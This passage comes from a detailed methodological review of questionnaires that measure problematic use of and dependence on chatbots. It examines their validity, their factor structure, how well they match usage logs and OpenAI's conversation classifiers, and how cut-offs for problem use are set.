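Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika had a comparison group that played word games instead of using a chatbot. It found no significant effect on loneliness. This doesn't conflict with the fall in loneliness among the ChatGPT users, which was only about 0.1 standard deviations, too small for a trial the size of the Replika one to detect reliably.

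Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether people kept using the chatbot or playing the games once they no longer had to. They had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial ended. Continued use isn't dependence, and people who volunteer for a study may not resemble those who seek out a companion app when they are lonely. But the comparison is useful because scales such as the PCUS have no such reference point. If people who play word games also open them without meaning to and put off their chores, the same answers about a chatbot are less alarming.

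Guingrich and Graziano cite another trial of similar length, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), as evidence against the idea that people become unusually attached or addicted to companion chatbots. Its comparison group used AI and the internet as they normally would, so the trial can test what happens when people use a chatbot more than usual, but not what happens when they stop.

Most studies longer than a month are observational. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. This seems to contradict the Chinese results, but both findings could be correct. Most of the Chinese pupils probably used voice assistants for small tasks, while the Character.AI users had chosen an app built for long conversations with invented characters. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person's well-being can decline without symptoms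 of depression or anxiety.

Researchers have since studied the same question in university students. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* examines whether dependence on AI for academic work is associated with later distress, and notes that multi-wave studies of smartphone addiction have found links with depression in both directions. Its definition of dependence is closer to cognitive reliance than to Huang and colleagues' addiction symptoms, so a different answer would not necessarily contradict theirs. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* uses three waves and proposes how dependence could come first. Students who feel insecure without AI may keep asking it for reassurance, and so avoid the uncertainty they need to learn to tolerate. But measuring dependence before anxiety doesn't by itself show that dependence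 caused the anxiety. A student afraid of failing a December exam may start relying on a chatbot in October, in which case the exam explains both the dependence and the anxiety that follows.

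## Do the scales measure what their names say?

To find out whether dependence on a chatbot leads to depression, researchers need a questionnaire that measures dependence, but many have used one that measures something else. Dagnino and colleagues compared how each study in their review defined problematic use with what its questionnaire items asked about. Of the 26 studies that gave a definition and could be classified, only ten used items that matched it, and two of those matched only in part.

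### Definitions and items

The table counts studies by definition (rows) and item content (columns). Six of the 37 studies are not in it, and three appear in two cells.

| Definition given | Items on compulsive use | Items on cognitive reliance | Items on emotional dependence | Mixed or unclear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive reliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
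| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The mismatch is worst for emotional dependence. Six studies defined their subject as emotional dependence, but four of them measured it with addiction items and only one with items about attachment. One of the four, Huang and colleagues' follow-up of Chinese adolescents, found that dependence did not predict later depression. That finding concerns symptoms such as excessive use and loss of control, and leaves open whether attachment to a chatbot predicts depression.

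These counts depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two of them agreed on 98 per cent of a test set of 100 abstracts when deciding which studies to include, but the review reports no agreement figure for the classification of items. Some items could fit two columns. For instance, the reviewers class discomfort without ChatGPT as attachment, but an addiction researcher might call it withdrawal.

One of the mixed scales comes from a study of college students by Long, Wang and Zhang (2025), who treat dependence mainly as a behaviour. The item "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" fits that definition, but "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" describes a relationship, and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" may only mean that the student finds it useful.

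The mixture matters because the study also examined satisfaction with ChatGPT. Suppose a scale has six such items, and satisfied students rate the one about finding information at 5 while dissatisfied students rate it at 2. If the two groups answer the other five items identically, the satisfied students still average half a point higher on the scale. A researcher would conclude that satisfaction is associated with dependence, although both groups find it equally easy to stop using ChatGPT.

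The Dependence on AI scale, which five of the 37 studies reused, has a stranger mix of five components: a feeling of vulnerability, concern about relevance and performance, a need to maintain an up-to-date image, a search for approval, and fear of becoming obsolete. An illustrator who refuses to use AI could agree that she fears becoming obsolete. One Peruvian study tested whether anxiety about AI correlates with dependence on it, but used a dependence scale with items on anxiety about AI, so a correlation was almost guaranteed.

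### The circularity objection

Suppose a researcher wants to show that people can become addicted to novels. She takes Griffiths's six components of addiction and writes an item for each, such as thinking about a novel while doing other things, reading to forget problems, or failing to read less. Keen readers agree with most of the items and occasional readers with few, so the answers form a single factor with a high alpha. Her scale separates keen readers from occasional ones, but it doesn't show that novels are addictive, because she assumed the form of an addiction when she wrote the items.

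Dagnino and colleagues make this objection to most chatbot scales, which in their view assume that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming problems. This differs from the charge that the scales treat ordinary use as a disorder, since a scale could be circular even if everyone who scored high on it were unwell. Some of the borrowing also looks arbitrary. Marriott and Pitardi (2024) included seven items from a fast-food addiction scale in a study of AI friendship apps, and Ali and colleagues (2024) used a smartphone questionnaire for social chatbots without reporting any adaptation.

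Even a careful procedure can leave the assumption untested. For *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) drafted 36 items, many of them from research on internet, smartphone and gaming addiction. Eight experts judged how well the items fitted four dimensions the team had already chosen: salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment. The team then found those four dimensions in the answers of 429 undergraduates and confirmed them with 490 others. In a third sample, the dimensions correlated at 0.34 to 0.54, which the team takes as support for Griffiths's model. But almost any groups of statements about heavy use would correlate to some extent. The finished scale, the GAI-AS, also has no separate dimension for tolerance or withdrawal, two of the model's six components.

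Borrowed items also limit what researchers can discover. Factor analysis can only group the items that people have answered, so it can't reveal a preference for chatbots over human company if no item is about it. Dagnino and colleagues think this may help explain why they found so little research on emotional attachment while journalists were reporting on romances with chatbots.

Still, borrowing items is a reasonable way to begin, because similar items make it easier to compare different technologies. The answers can also provide evidence against the model, since items may fail to group as it predicts. Dagnino and colleagues accept that some studies have found signs of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use. They object mainly to researchers relying on these criteria alone and skipping the tests that should follow.

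Such tests must be able to show that the addiction model is wrong. Researchers could mix the borrowed items with others on usefulness, trust and companionship, and see whether the borrowed ones form a separate factor. They could then check whether people who score high on that factor have more trouble at work, at home or with sleep than people who use chatbots just as often but score low. To test the withdrawal item, they could ask people to go without the chatbot for a week and see whether those who had agreed with the item feel worse or merely get less done. Dagnino and colleagues also want confirmatory factor analysis, tests of measurement invariance, and evidence that the scales measure something other than attitudes to AI, anxiety about AI and general technology use. They consider the current evidence underdeveloped by these standards.

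### How a poorly fitting scale passed as valid

Confirmatory factor analysis is a useful check only if researchers treat poor fit as evidence against the scale. Tiring and İslamoğlu gave their Turkish version of the PCUS to 301 adults and tested whether one factor could explain the answers. The CFI was 0.819, the RMSEA 0.178 and the SRMR 0.107, so the model failed even the looser benchmarks of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.08. They first describe the fit as "weak to moderate", then as acceptable, and conclude that the scale is valid and reliable.

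Isbulan and colleagues fitted a one-factor model to their four-dimensional scale to show that one factor could not explain the answers. The model's RMSEA was 0.170, and they judged the fit clearly inadequate. The Turkish PCUS had a slightly worse RMSEA.

The Turkish items seem to form two groups, which may explain what went wrong. In the published correlations, items 1 to 4 correlate with one another at 0.55 on average and items 5 to 10 at 0.72, but items from different groups correlate at only 0.39 on average. If the Turkish version keeps the order of the English one, items 1 to 4 cover preoccupation, unplanned use, withdrawal and growing use, while items 5 to 10 cover failed control, various harms and secrecy. The total score may therefore mix two different things, being absorbed in ChatGPT and being harmed by it. Tiring and İslamoğlu suggest that future researchers try a two-factor version.

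The alpha of 0.91 does not make up for the poor fit, because alpha depends on the number of items and their average correlation, not on how the items group. The 55 pairs of items in the Turkish version have an average correlation of 0.51. For 11 items with equal variances, that gives an alpha of 0.92, close to the reported value. Alpha would also be 0.92 if every pair correlated at exactly 0.51, and a single factor would then fit perfectly.

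The sample may also have raised alpha. The team recruited people who said they were active ChatGPT users, but 105 of the 301 reported 0 hours of use. Some may have rounded down from less than an hour. People who barely use a chatbot will disagree with nearly every item, and a large group of them makes the items correlate even if the items have little else in common.

The analysis has other weaknesses. The team used the same 301 people to explore the structure and to confirm it, so the poor result came from a fairly easy test. The chi-square in the abstract, 2,319.7, comes from a preliminary test of whether the items correlate at all. The other indices imply a chi-square of about 450 for the model itself, with 44 degrees of freedom. A plain one-factor model would have 44 degrees of freedom, but the paper says the team let some items share variation beyond the common factor to improve the fit.

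Researchers can make a model look better than it is by allowing for extra similarity between certain pairs of items. Isbulan and colleagues made this adjustment to the GAI-AS after examining where their model fit poorly, and the adjusted model reached a CFI of 0.98. A plain four-factor model of the scale's 18 items has 129 degrees of freedom. The reported RMSEA is consistent with 120 (the paper prints 113), so the team probably adjusted nine pairs. Each adjustment may be sensible if the paired items have similar wording, but the adjusted model then needs testing on new people.

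The PCUS already had a Turkish version when Tiring and İslamoğlu submitted theirs. They write that no validated Turkish version existed, but a July 2025 search by Dagnino and colleagues had found one by Maral and colleagues (2025). According to Vasiliu, Maral and colleagues tested it on 391 adults and kept all 11 items. Vasiliu calls that version validated but gives no fit statistics, so readers can't tell from the summary whether a single factor fit better there. Vasiliu also describes four answer options, while the newer version has five. Turkish researchers now have two questionnaires with the same name, and a total of 30 is well above the midpoint of the earlier one but below the midpoint of the newer one.

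### How different are the scores from related ones?

A questionnaire on problematic chatbot use adds little if researchers could learn the same thing by asking how often people use chatbots, or from a measure of enthusiasm for AI or an internet-addiction test. The table gives some of the reported overlaps. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, except for the GAI-AS, where it is the share of variation in scores explained by frequency group.

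| Scale | Compared with | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish PCUS | Dependence on AI scale | 0.52 | 27% |
| Six-item scale of problematic generative AI use | Intolerance of uncertainty | 0.35 | 12% |
| Five craving items adapted to AI | Short-video addiction | 0.22 | 5% |
| CAIDS | Frequency of use | 0.36 | 13% |
| GAI-AS | Frequency of use | – | 6% |
| AIDep-22 | Time spent | 0.12 | 1% |

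The evidence is most reassuring on whether the scales measure more than frequency of use. Daily users had the highest average on every dimension of the GAI-AS, but frequency accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in salience and 2 per cent in functional impairment. Most of the variation in these scores must come from something else, although people estimated their own use only roughly, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

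Use and attachment may be harder to separate among people who use companion apps. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) measured how intensively Character.AI users used its chatbots with seven items, ranging from daily chatting time to whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. A model with separate factors for behaviour and attitude fitted slightly better than a one-factor model, but the two factors correlated at 0.88, so the researchers combined them into one score. The scale measures intensity rather than harm, but a finding that dependence and frequency of use are distinct among students may still not hold for these users.

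The scales may also partly measure how much people like AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people with higher scores on either half of the LLM-D12 were more accepting of AI, and some items in other scales amount to praise for a useful product. Opinions of AI can also affect the measures that researchers compare with dependence. In one study in Dagnino and colleagues' review, students with more academic confidence relied more on AI, but the confidence measure partly reflected how effective they thought AI was. The result may only mean that people use AI more when they think it works.

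The comparison with general problematic internet use matters most because most of the criteria came from there. Maral and colleagues found that people with higher PCUS scores tended to report more internet and gaming addiction, but neither Isbulan and colleagues nor Dagnino and colleagues say how strong the link was. Its strength affects how much the chatbot score adds to an internet-addiction score. For example, problematic chatbot use might correlate at 0.40 with poor sleep, and internet addiction at 0.50. If the two scores correlated at 0.30 with each other, the chatbot score would still correlate at 0.30 with poor sleep after adjustment for internet addiction. If they correlated at 0.70, the adjusted correlation would be only 0.08, and a doctor who already had the internet-addiction score would learn almost nothing more about poor sleep from the chatbot questionnaire.

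The correlation of 0.52 between the Turkish PCUS and the Dependence on AI scale is hard to interpret. Tiring and İslamoğlu cite it as a sign that the two scales measure similar things, then use a different test to show that they are distinct. Both can be true, but researchers who do not say in advance how large a correlation they expect can count almost any result as a success. The Dependence on AI scale also covers fear of obsolescence, so its correlation with the PCUS is weak evidence that the PCUS measures loss of control.

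Dagnino and colleagues say that the main scales have not yet been cross-validated, and recommend comparing them before anyone develops new ones. Researchers could give the PCUS, the CAIDS and the LLM-D12 to the same people and analyse all 43 items together to see whether the scales measure three different things. Fang and colleagues' participants answered both the PCUS and the craving items, so the data for a smaller comparison already exist.

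An easier test would be to randomly assign students to answer the same items about ChatGPT, a search engine or a word processor. If students seemed as dependent on word processors as on ChatGPT, the items would be measuring reliance on tools in general. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* made a similar change for another reason, rewording a scale written for conversational AI to refer to generative AI, a category that includes image generators. The items still fitted one factor well, which shows that they belong together but not which technology people had in mind when they answered.

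### Comparing groups, and the people missing from the samples

Comparisons between groups require measurement invariance. Researchers test first whether the items form the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people with the same underlying level of the problem give the same average answer to each item. Comparing average scores is justified only if the last condition also holds. The PCUS item on hiding use could easily fail that condition, because a 14-year-old whose parents have banned ChatGPT has a reason to hide even light use that an adult living alone does not.

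Wang and colleagues tested invariance across sex and school type among their Chinese pupils, and Wei and colleagues ran similar checks on their five-item scale. Other teams have compared groups without this evidence. Isbulan and colleagues write that they evaluated invariance, but their results section contains no such test. They found no difference between men and women, whereas men scored higher than women on the original PCUS and the CAIDS. The disagreement could come from the samples, the scales, or how men and women interpret the items.

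Evidence across languages is also thin. The two factors found in translations of the LLM-D12 meet only the first condition. For the Turkish PCUS, five translators produced the Turkish text and five others translated it back into English. Three experts then reviewed the wording, and 20 people discussed it in interviews. These steps help to ensure that the sentences mean the same thing, but researchers would have to analyse Taiwanese and Turkish answers together to find out whether users with the same problem would get the same score in both countries.

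The 37 studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review rely heavily on students and come from few countries, with 17 from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines. In the Turkish PCUS sample, 73 per cent were aged 18 to 28 and only five people were over 50. Students have deadlines, grades and work that a chatbot can do for them, so academic stress may be an important cause of their dependence but irrelevant to a retired person with a companion app. Research on cognitive reliance comes almost entirely from education.

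Researchers know much less about people who use chatbots for company. Only three of the 37 studies measured attachment itself, so there is little basis for saying what a typical score is among companion-app users, or whether the items work the same way for them as for students. A man who talks to the same character every night may disagree with an item about putting off necessary tasks, even if he has stopped seeing his friends.

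Researchers also don't know how the scales work with psychiatric patients. Vasiliu counts at least seven instruments, each with only a few supporting studies, and notes that the evidence still lacks clinical correlates. Depression is a particular problem because it commonly causes loss of interest, poor sleep and trouble starting tasks, and the PCUS has an item on each. A depressed patient might blame the chatbot for all three when the illness caused them. This could also explain part of the correlation between PCUS scores and depressive symptoms. Researchers could check by giving the scale to people who use a chatbot for only a few minutes a week, some with depression and some without. If those with depression scored clearly higher, the PCUS would be measuring their illness as well as their use.

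## Do scores match behaviour and people's own judgement?

In a survey of young Americans, people who called themselves dependent on chatbots tended to disagree with the items on dependence scales. Scores also match behaviour only loosely. Phone users' answers correlate weakly with logs of their phone use, and OpenAI's automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations found no clear link between the conversations and users' initial scores for emotional dependence or problematic use.

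### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They recruited participants in summer 2025 through an intern newsletter and Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants first explained what AI dependence meant to them, then rated how much they agreed that they felt dependent themselves. Seventy-four somewhat or strongly agreed.

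Everyone also answered 20 items from existing scales: eight that the team attributes to the PCUS, six on emotional dependence, and six on AI dependence and addiction. The table shows the median answers to 12 of these items and to four questions about use. Higher numbers mean more agreement or more use. The last column shows how strongly each answer correlated with how dependent people felt.

| Item or question, paraphrased | Range | Self-described dependent (74) | Others (216) | Correlation |
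|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully absorbed while using it | 1–4 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Relies on it too much | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Uneasy, anxious or upset without it | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Opens it without having meant to | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Puts off necessary tasks because of it | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Finds use hard to control | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Has tried to cut down and failed | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
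| Loses sleep over it | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Always needs it to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Could not bear to lose access | 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Emotionally dependent on it | 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Would like to make friends with it | 1–5 | 2 | 1 | 0.34 |
| **How often they use it** | 1–7 | 5 | 3 | 0.53 |
| **How much their use has changed** | 1–7 | 5 | 4 | 0.35 |
| **How long ago they started** | 1–7 | 4 | 4 | 0.21 |
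| **How long one session lasts** | 1–7 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 |

The other 216 people had a median of 1, the lowest possible answer, on all 20 scale items. The self-described dependent group had a median of 1 on 11 items, and its median was on the agreeing side for only one, about being fully absorbed. That item has no counterpart among the 11 PCUS items that Fang and colleagues printed, and absorption is not in itself a harm. Some of the 74 people in the dependent group could still have had serious symptoms, because a median of 1 means only that at least half of the group chose the lowest answer.

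The items were better at ranking people by how dependent they felt than at identifying dependent people, since all 20 correlated positively with the self-ratings. If correlations between items within each set are about 0.5, as in the Turkish PCUS, the totals of the three sets would correlate with the self-ratings at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The single question about frequency of use correlated with the self-ratings at least as strongly, at 0.53.

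### What they meant by dependence

Participants described three things that make someone dependent. One was chronic use, or turning to the chatbot first and for everything. Another was efficiency, or using it to save time on routine work. One programmer now reviewed code they would once have written. The third was delegation, or handing over the thinking. One student relied on a chatbot to pass a maths class, and another participant felt a need to consult one before making any decision.

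They also described the consequences. The programmer's coding skills were fading, and other participants had begun to question their own abilities. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot". Participants who knew someone they considered dependent raised the same themes. One worried about a parent who had asked a chatbot when the children should get up and go to bed.

People who described themselves as dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not separate the two groups. This may be because this kind of dependence consists largely of small requests, such as where to eat, how to answer a text or whether to see a doctor, which may take two minutes each. How often someone asks reflects how readily they turn to the chatbot. Session length depends more on the task, and a long session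 may be a single afternoon of fixing code.

The link with frequency is partly circular, because people who define dependence as frequent use will call themselves dependent if they use a chatbot often. Milton and colleagues contrast their result with laws in some US states that require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so long sessions could still be a warning sign among users of companion apps.

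### A missed problem or a loose word?

Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink how they measure dependence, starting from people's own experience. Their participants complained mainly of fading skills and lost confidence, and the addiction and craving items don't cover either. A student who learned nothing all year because a chatbot wrote all her assignments would still score low on the PCUS if she slept well, saw her friends and had never tried to cut down.

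This criticism applies to the scales the team used, but less to the LLM-D12, the CAIDS and the AIDep-22, which all cover cognitive reliance.

The other possibility is that people use the word "dependent" loosely, as when they say they depend on coffee. The typical self-described dependent person disagreed that they relied too much on chatbots, which supports this explanation and suggests that many of the 74 felt dependent without thinking it excessive. The questionnaire may have encouraged this by telling participants that dependence can be harmless, as with needing glasses to see. The dependent group also liked chatbots more in general, and typically agreed strongly that chatbots made life easier.

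These answers make it unlikely that the 74 people had a disorder that the scales failed to detect. The comments about fading skills are harder to dismiss, but nobody tested the skills. Researchers could ask programmers who feel dependent and equally experienced programmers who don't to write code without a chatbot, then repeat the test a year later. If the skills of those who feel dependent declined faster, the scales would be failing to measure a real problem.

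The wording of the question may matter too. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,590 TikTok users six items modelled on the Bergen scales and asked whether they considered themselves addicted. Of the 276 who said yes, 71 per cent scored at least 3 out of 5 on four or more items. Agreement was much closer than among the chatbot users, but the question asked directly about addiction, which the items are designed to measure, and the team counted the middle answer as a symptom.

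### What phone logs showed

Researchers had already compared questionnaires about phone use with records of behaviour. Ellis and colleagues (2019) compared ten smartphone scales and three single estimates of use with tracking data, and found that all correlated positively but weakly with actual use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) then combined results from 47 studies, mostly about phones or social media.

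| Compared with logged use | Results combined | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports of how much they use | 66 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Scores on problematic-use scales | 40 | 0.25 | 6% |

Researchers can't correct self-reported use with a simple adjustment, because the errors go in both directions. In 49 comparisons of average reported use with average logged use, reported use was more than 5 per cent too high in 23, more than 5 per cent too low in 23, and within 5 per cent in three.

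The weak correlation for problematic-use scales is not necessarily a fault. These scales are meant to measure harm and loss of control, which can differ greatly between two people who spend the same hours on a phone. The weak correlation is a problem when researchers use the scores to draw conclusions about the effects of phone use itself, which Parry and colleagues say happens often.

The weak correlation for self-reports matters more for research on chatbots, which mostly relies on people's own estimates of their use. Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hardest to recall behaviour that is frequent and woven into other activities, and asking a chatbot something several times a day is like that. Such errors usually make a link look weaker than it is. AIDep-22 scores correlated at only 0.12 with the time students said they spent using AI. If students estimate AI use as badly as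 people estimate phone use, where estimates correlate at 0.38 with actual use, and if their errors are unrelated to dependence, the correlation with actual time would be about 0.12 / 0.38, or 0.32. Dependence and heavy use may therefore overlap more than chatbot surveys suggest.

### Do people know what they use chatbots for?

People can also be wrong about the kind of help they ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) drew on 140,834 messages from ChatGPT or Claude histories donated by 52 Americans. The researchers used a language model to sort personal questions into eight roles. In four, called oracle roles, the user asks for a verdict, a decision or a finished text. In the other four, the user asks for help working something out or improving a draft. For example, "What should my fitness goals be?" falls under an oracle role because it asks the chatbot to decide,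 while a request for ways to choose fitness goals does not.

Two human experts agreed with the model's labels about as well as they agreed with each other, which was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are therefore reasonable but far from exact.

Before seeing their results, participants ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, while random guessing among eight roles would produce six or seven correct answers on average. Participants tended to underestimate their use of AI in oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for other roles.

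Questionnaires may miss some cognitive reliance. The LLM-D12 includes an item on whether people go to a chatbot first for help with decisions, but Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate how often they ask it to decide. A participant who answers truthfully could therefore score too low. However, people who ask a chatbot to decide may not follow its answer. Someone may ask whether to change jobs just to see how the answer feels.

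After seeing the analysis, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. The analysis may have influenced these answers, since participants had just learned how often they asked to be told what to think or do. But it also gave them a better basis for judging their use than memory alone.

### How OpenAI's classifiers work

Researchers can also look for signs of dependence in the conversations themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab describe 25 automated classifiers for this purpose. Each is a question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". One question is whether the chatbot used a pet name such as "honey", and another is whether the user seems distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

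Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one gives a positive result, the system runs whichever of 20 more specific classifiers are linked to it. Each of these checks what the user writes, what the chatbot writes, or an exchange between them. The researchers then calculate the share of each person's conversations that trigger each classifier, without any human reading the conversations.

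The dependence classifier is designed to detect reliance on the chatbot for emotional validation or support. It would therefore miss a student who delegates a maths class to the chatbot, as well as most of what Milton and colleagues' participants called dependence.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of OpenAI's own example conversations but report no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes, and they use the classifiers to describe broad patterns rather than to judge individual conversations.

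In the four-week trial, the team counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered a classifier, which makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages, it will flag about 10 per cent of harmless 10-message conversations and 63 per cent of harmless 100-message ones. Heavy users tended to have longer conversations. When the team corrected for length, they still triggered the classifiers more often, but the difference was smaller. For ordinary ChatGPT accounts, the system classified each conversation as a whole, which largely avoids the problem.

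### How closely the classifiers follow people's answers

The platform study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered an 11-question pop-up survey. The heavy users gave only slightly different answers from the random sample, although they triggered every classifier more often.

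Averages give little information about the small number of people who may have a problem. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues matched survey answers to classified conversations for about 400 heavy users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence and the other broad themes. They also expressed affection and sought support more often. The team presents these links in charts without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to judge how strong the links are.

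The survey was also a limited test of dependence. Its closest question was whether people would be upset to lose access for a while, and it had no questions about failing to cut down, losing sleep or neglecting other tasks. People chose whether to answer. The survey appeared only on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so it probably missed many people who used ChatGPT mainly by talking to it.

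The trial provided a more direct test, because participants completed the PCUS and the craving items and the team classified their 31,857 conversations. People who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, but initial scores on emotional dependence and problematic use showed no similar pattern. The classifiers and scales could still be valid, because most participants scored near the minimum, which left little variation to detect, and two-thirds of participants had assigned topics. Still, there is better evidence that the classifiers detect feelings of friendship than that they detect what the dependence scales measure.

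### Predicting a score from behaviour

A stricter test is to predict people's questionnaire scores from their behaviour alone. Yang and colleagues tried this using data donated by 107 of the TikTok users in their survey. The users they had classified as highly likely to be addicted watched for longer and came back more often during the day, but predictions based on usage were only moderately accurate, with a reported F1 score of at least 0.55. F1 combines the share of flagged people who belong to the group with the share of the group that gets flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In the full survey, 27 per cent of people belonged to the highly likely group. If the share was the same among the donors, flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.43.

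Conversations contain more information than viewing times, since people tell chatbots about their worries and daily lives. But much of the harm that the scales cover happens outside those conversations. A man whose work is suffering because of his companion app may never mention his job to it, and the app has no record of the friends he has stopped calling.

Low scores also make predictions look better than they are. In the four-week trial, a program that predicted the average PCUS score for everyone after the first week would have had a typical error of only 0.35 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but it would not have identified anyone with a problem. Researchers who predict scores from chat logs should therefore report how many high scorers they find, as well as the average error.

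Comparing scores with chat histories requires conversations from people who may not want to share them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) combines a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users with chat histories from 237 of them, who received an extra $20 for donating. It adjusts for differences between donors and others with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and uses that estimate to correct the results. The correction works best when some factor affects the decision to donate but not the outcome. Such a factor is hard to find if the loneliest people also have the most private conversations. A program trained on the donors' chats could predict donors' scores well but still fail for people who didn't share their chats.

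## Where does heavy use end and a problem begin?

None of the main chatbot scales has a cut-off that researchers have checked against an independent judgement of who has a problem. When researchers report a percentage of users as dependent, they have usually set the cut-off at a convenient point on the answer scale or derived it from the questionnaire answers themselves. Critics suspect that many of the people above these cut-offs are simply keen users.

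### Which scales have a cut-off?

Barrios and colleagues state that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off and treat its scores as a matter of degree. The scoring instructions for the LLM-D12 explain how to add up the items but give no threshold. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* calls the scale a measure of "dependency intensity" and suggests adding clinical criteria if the aim is diagnosis. Vasiliu describes the PCUS and six other instruments without giving a cut-off for any. Chen and colleagues compared average CAIDS scores and calculated correlations, neither of which requires a cut-off.

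Researchers did set a threshold between heavy and problematic use for three other scales, including the eight-item Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale (PUGAIS-8), which Wang and colleagues adapted from a smartphone addiction scale.

| Scale | Possible scores | Line | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' five items | Average of 1–4 | Above 2 | Fixed point on the answer scale |
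| AIDep-22 | Average of 1–5 | 3.5 or more | Fixed point on the answer scale |
| PUGAIS-8 | Total of 8–32 | Above 20.5 | Statistical grouping of the same answers |

The widely cited prevalence figures of 17 and 24 per cent for Chinese adolescents are based on a cutoff score of 2. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had formally validated this cutoff.

### Counting criteria, or requiring all of them

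The DSM-5's proposed rule for gaming requires at least five of nine criteria within 12 months. Any of 256 combinations satisfies it, and two gamers who each meet five criteria may have only one in common.

To apply such a rule to a questionnaire, researchers must also decide which answers count as meeting a criterion. Suppose a student answers 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 on a six-item scale that runs from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). She meets four criteria if a 3 counts, but none if the minimum is 4. With yes-or-no questions, she makes that decision herself. *Social development level, digital literacy, problematic social network use and online collaborative learning* used nine such questions about social media and set the cutoff at six, noting that this cutoff identifies at-risk behaviour and doesn't establish a diagnosis.

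The ICD-11 instead requires every core feature of gaming disorder: impaired control, growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. Heavy users who suffer no ill effects therefore can't qualify, but the same rule can miss people in difficulty. A man who can't stop consulting a chatbot at work, and has had two warnings from his employer, may still play football and see his friends as often as before, and so not meet the second requirement.

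Vasiliu's four provisional signs of problematic chatbot use fall somewhere between these approaches. He suggests that "several" should be present but doesn't say how many.

### Distance from the average

Another method is to call a score high if it is far above the average. This can go wrong, as research on nomophobia (anxiety about being without a smartphone) shows. *Classification of nomophobia among Chinese college students* (Luo, Bei and colleagues, 2024) reports published rates from 6 per cent to nearly 100 per cent and attributes the extremes mainly to inappropriate scoring.

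In an earlier study, Ma and Liu counted nomophobia as absent only in people who scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and reported that 82.9 per cent of their Chinese participants had it. But in any bell-shaped distribution, about 84 per cent of people score above that point, so the method would have given much the same figure for a population that hardly cared about phones.

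Percentile cutoffs have a similar defect. Another team set the cutoff for problematic use at the 95th percentile, which classes about 5 per cent of the sample used to set it as problematic users, whether or not any of them are unwell. A third scheme divides questionnaire totals into fixed bands. The lowest possible total is 20, and only that score counts as no problem. Someone who strongly disagrees with 19 statements and disagrees with one is therefore classed as a mild case, which may explain some of the rates near 100 per cent.

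Cutoffs based on the average can also be very low when most people score near the minimum, as they did in the four-week ChatGPT trial. A cutoff two standard deviations above that trial's average PCUS score after the first week would be 1.90, or a total of about 21 out of 55. A participant could exceed it by choosing the second-lowest answer to every item. That score would be unusual in the group, but it would not suggest harm.

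### Groups found in the answers

Latent profile analysis avoids choosing a line in advance. It sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and the researcher then treats the highest-scoring group as the likely cases. (Researchers call it latent class analysis when they treat the answers as categories.)

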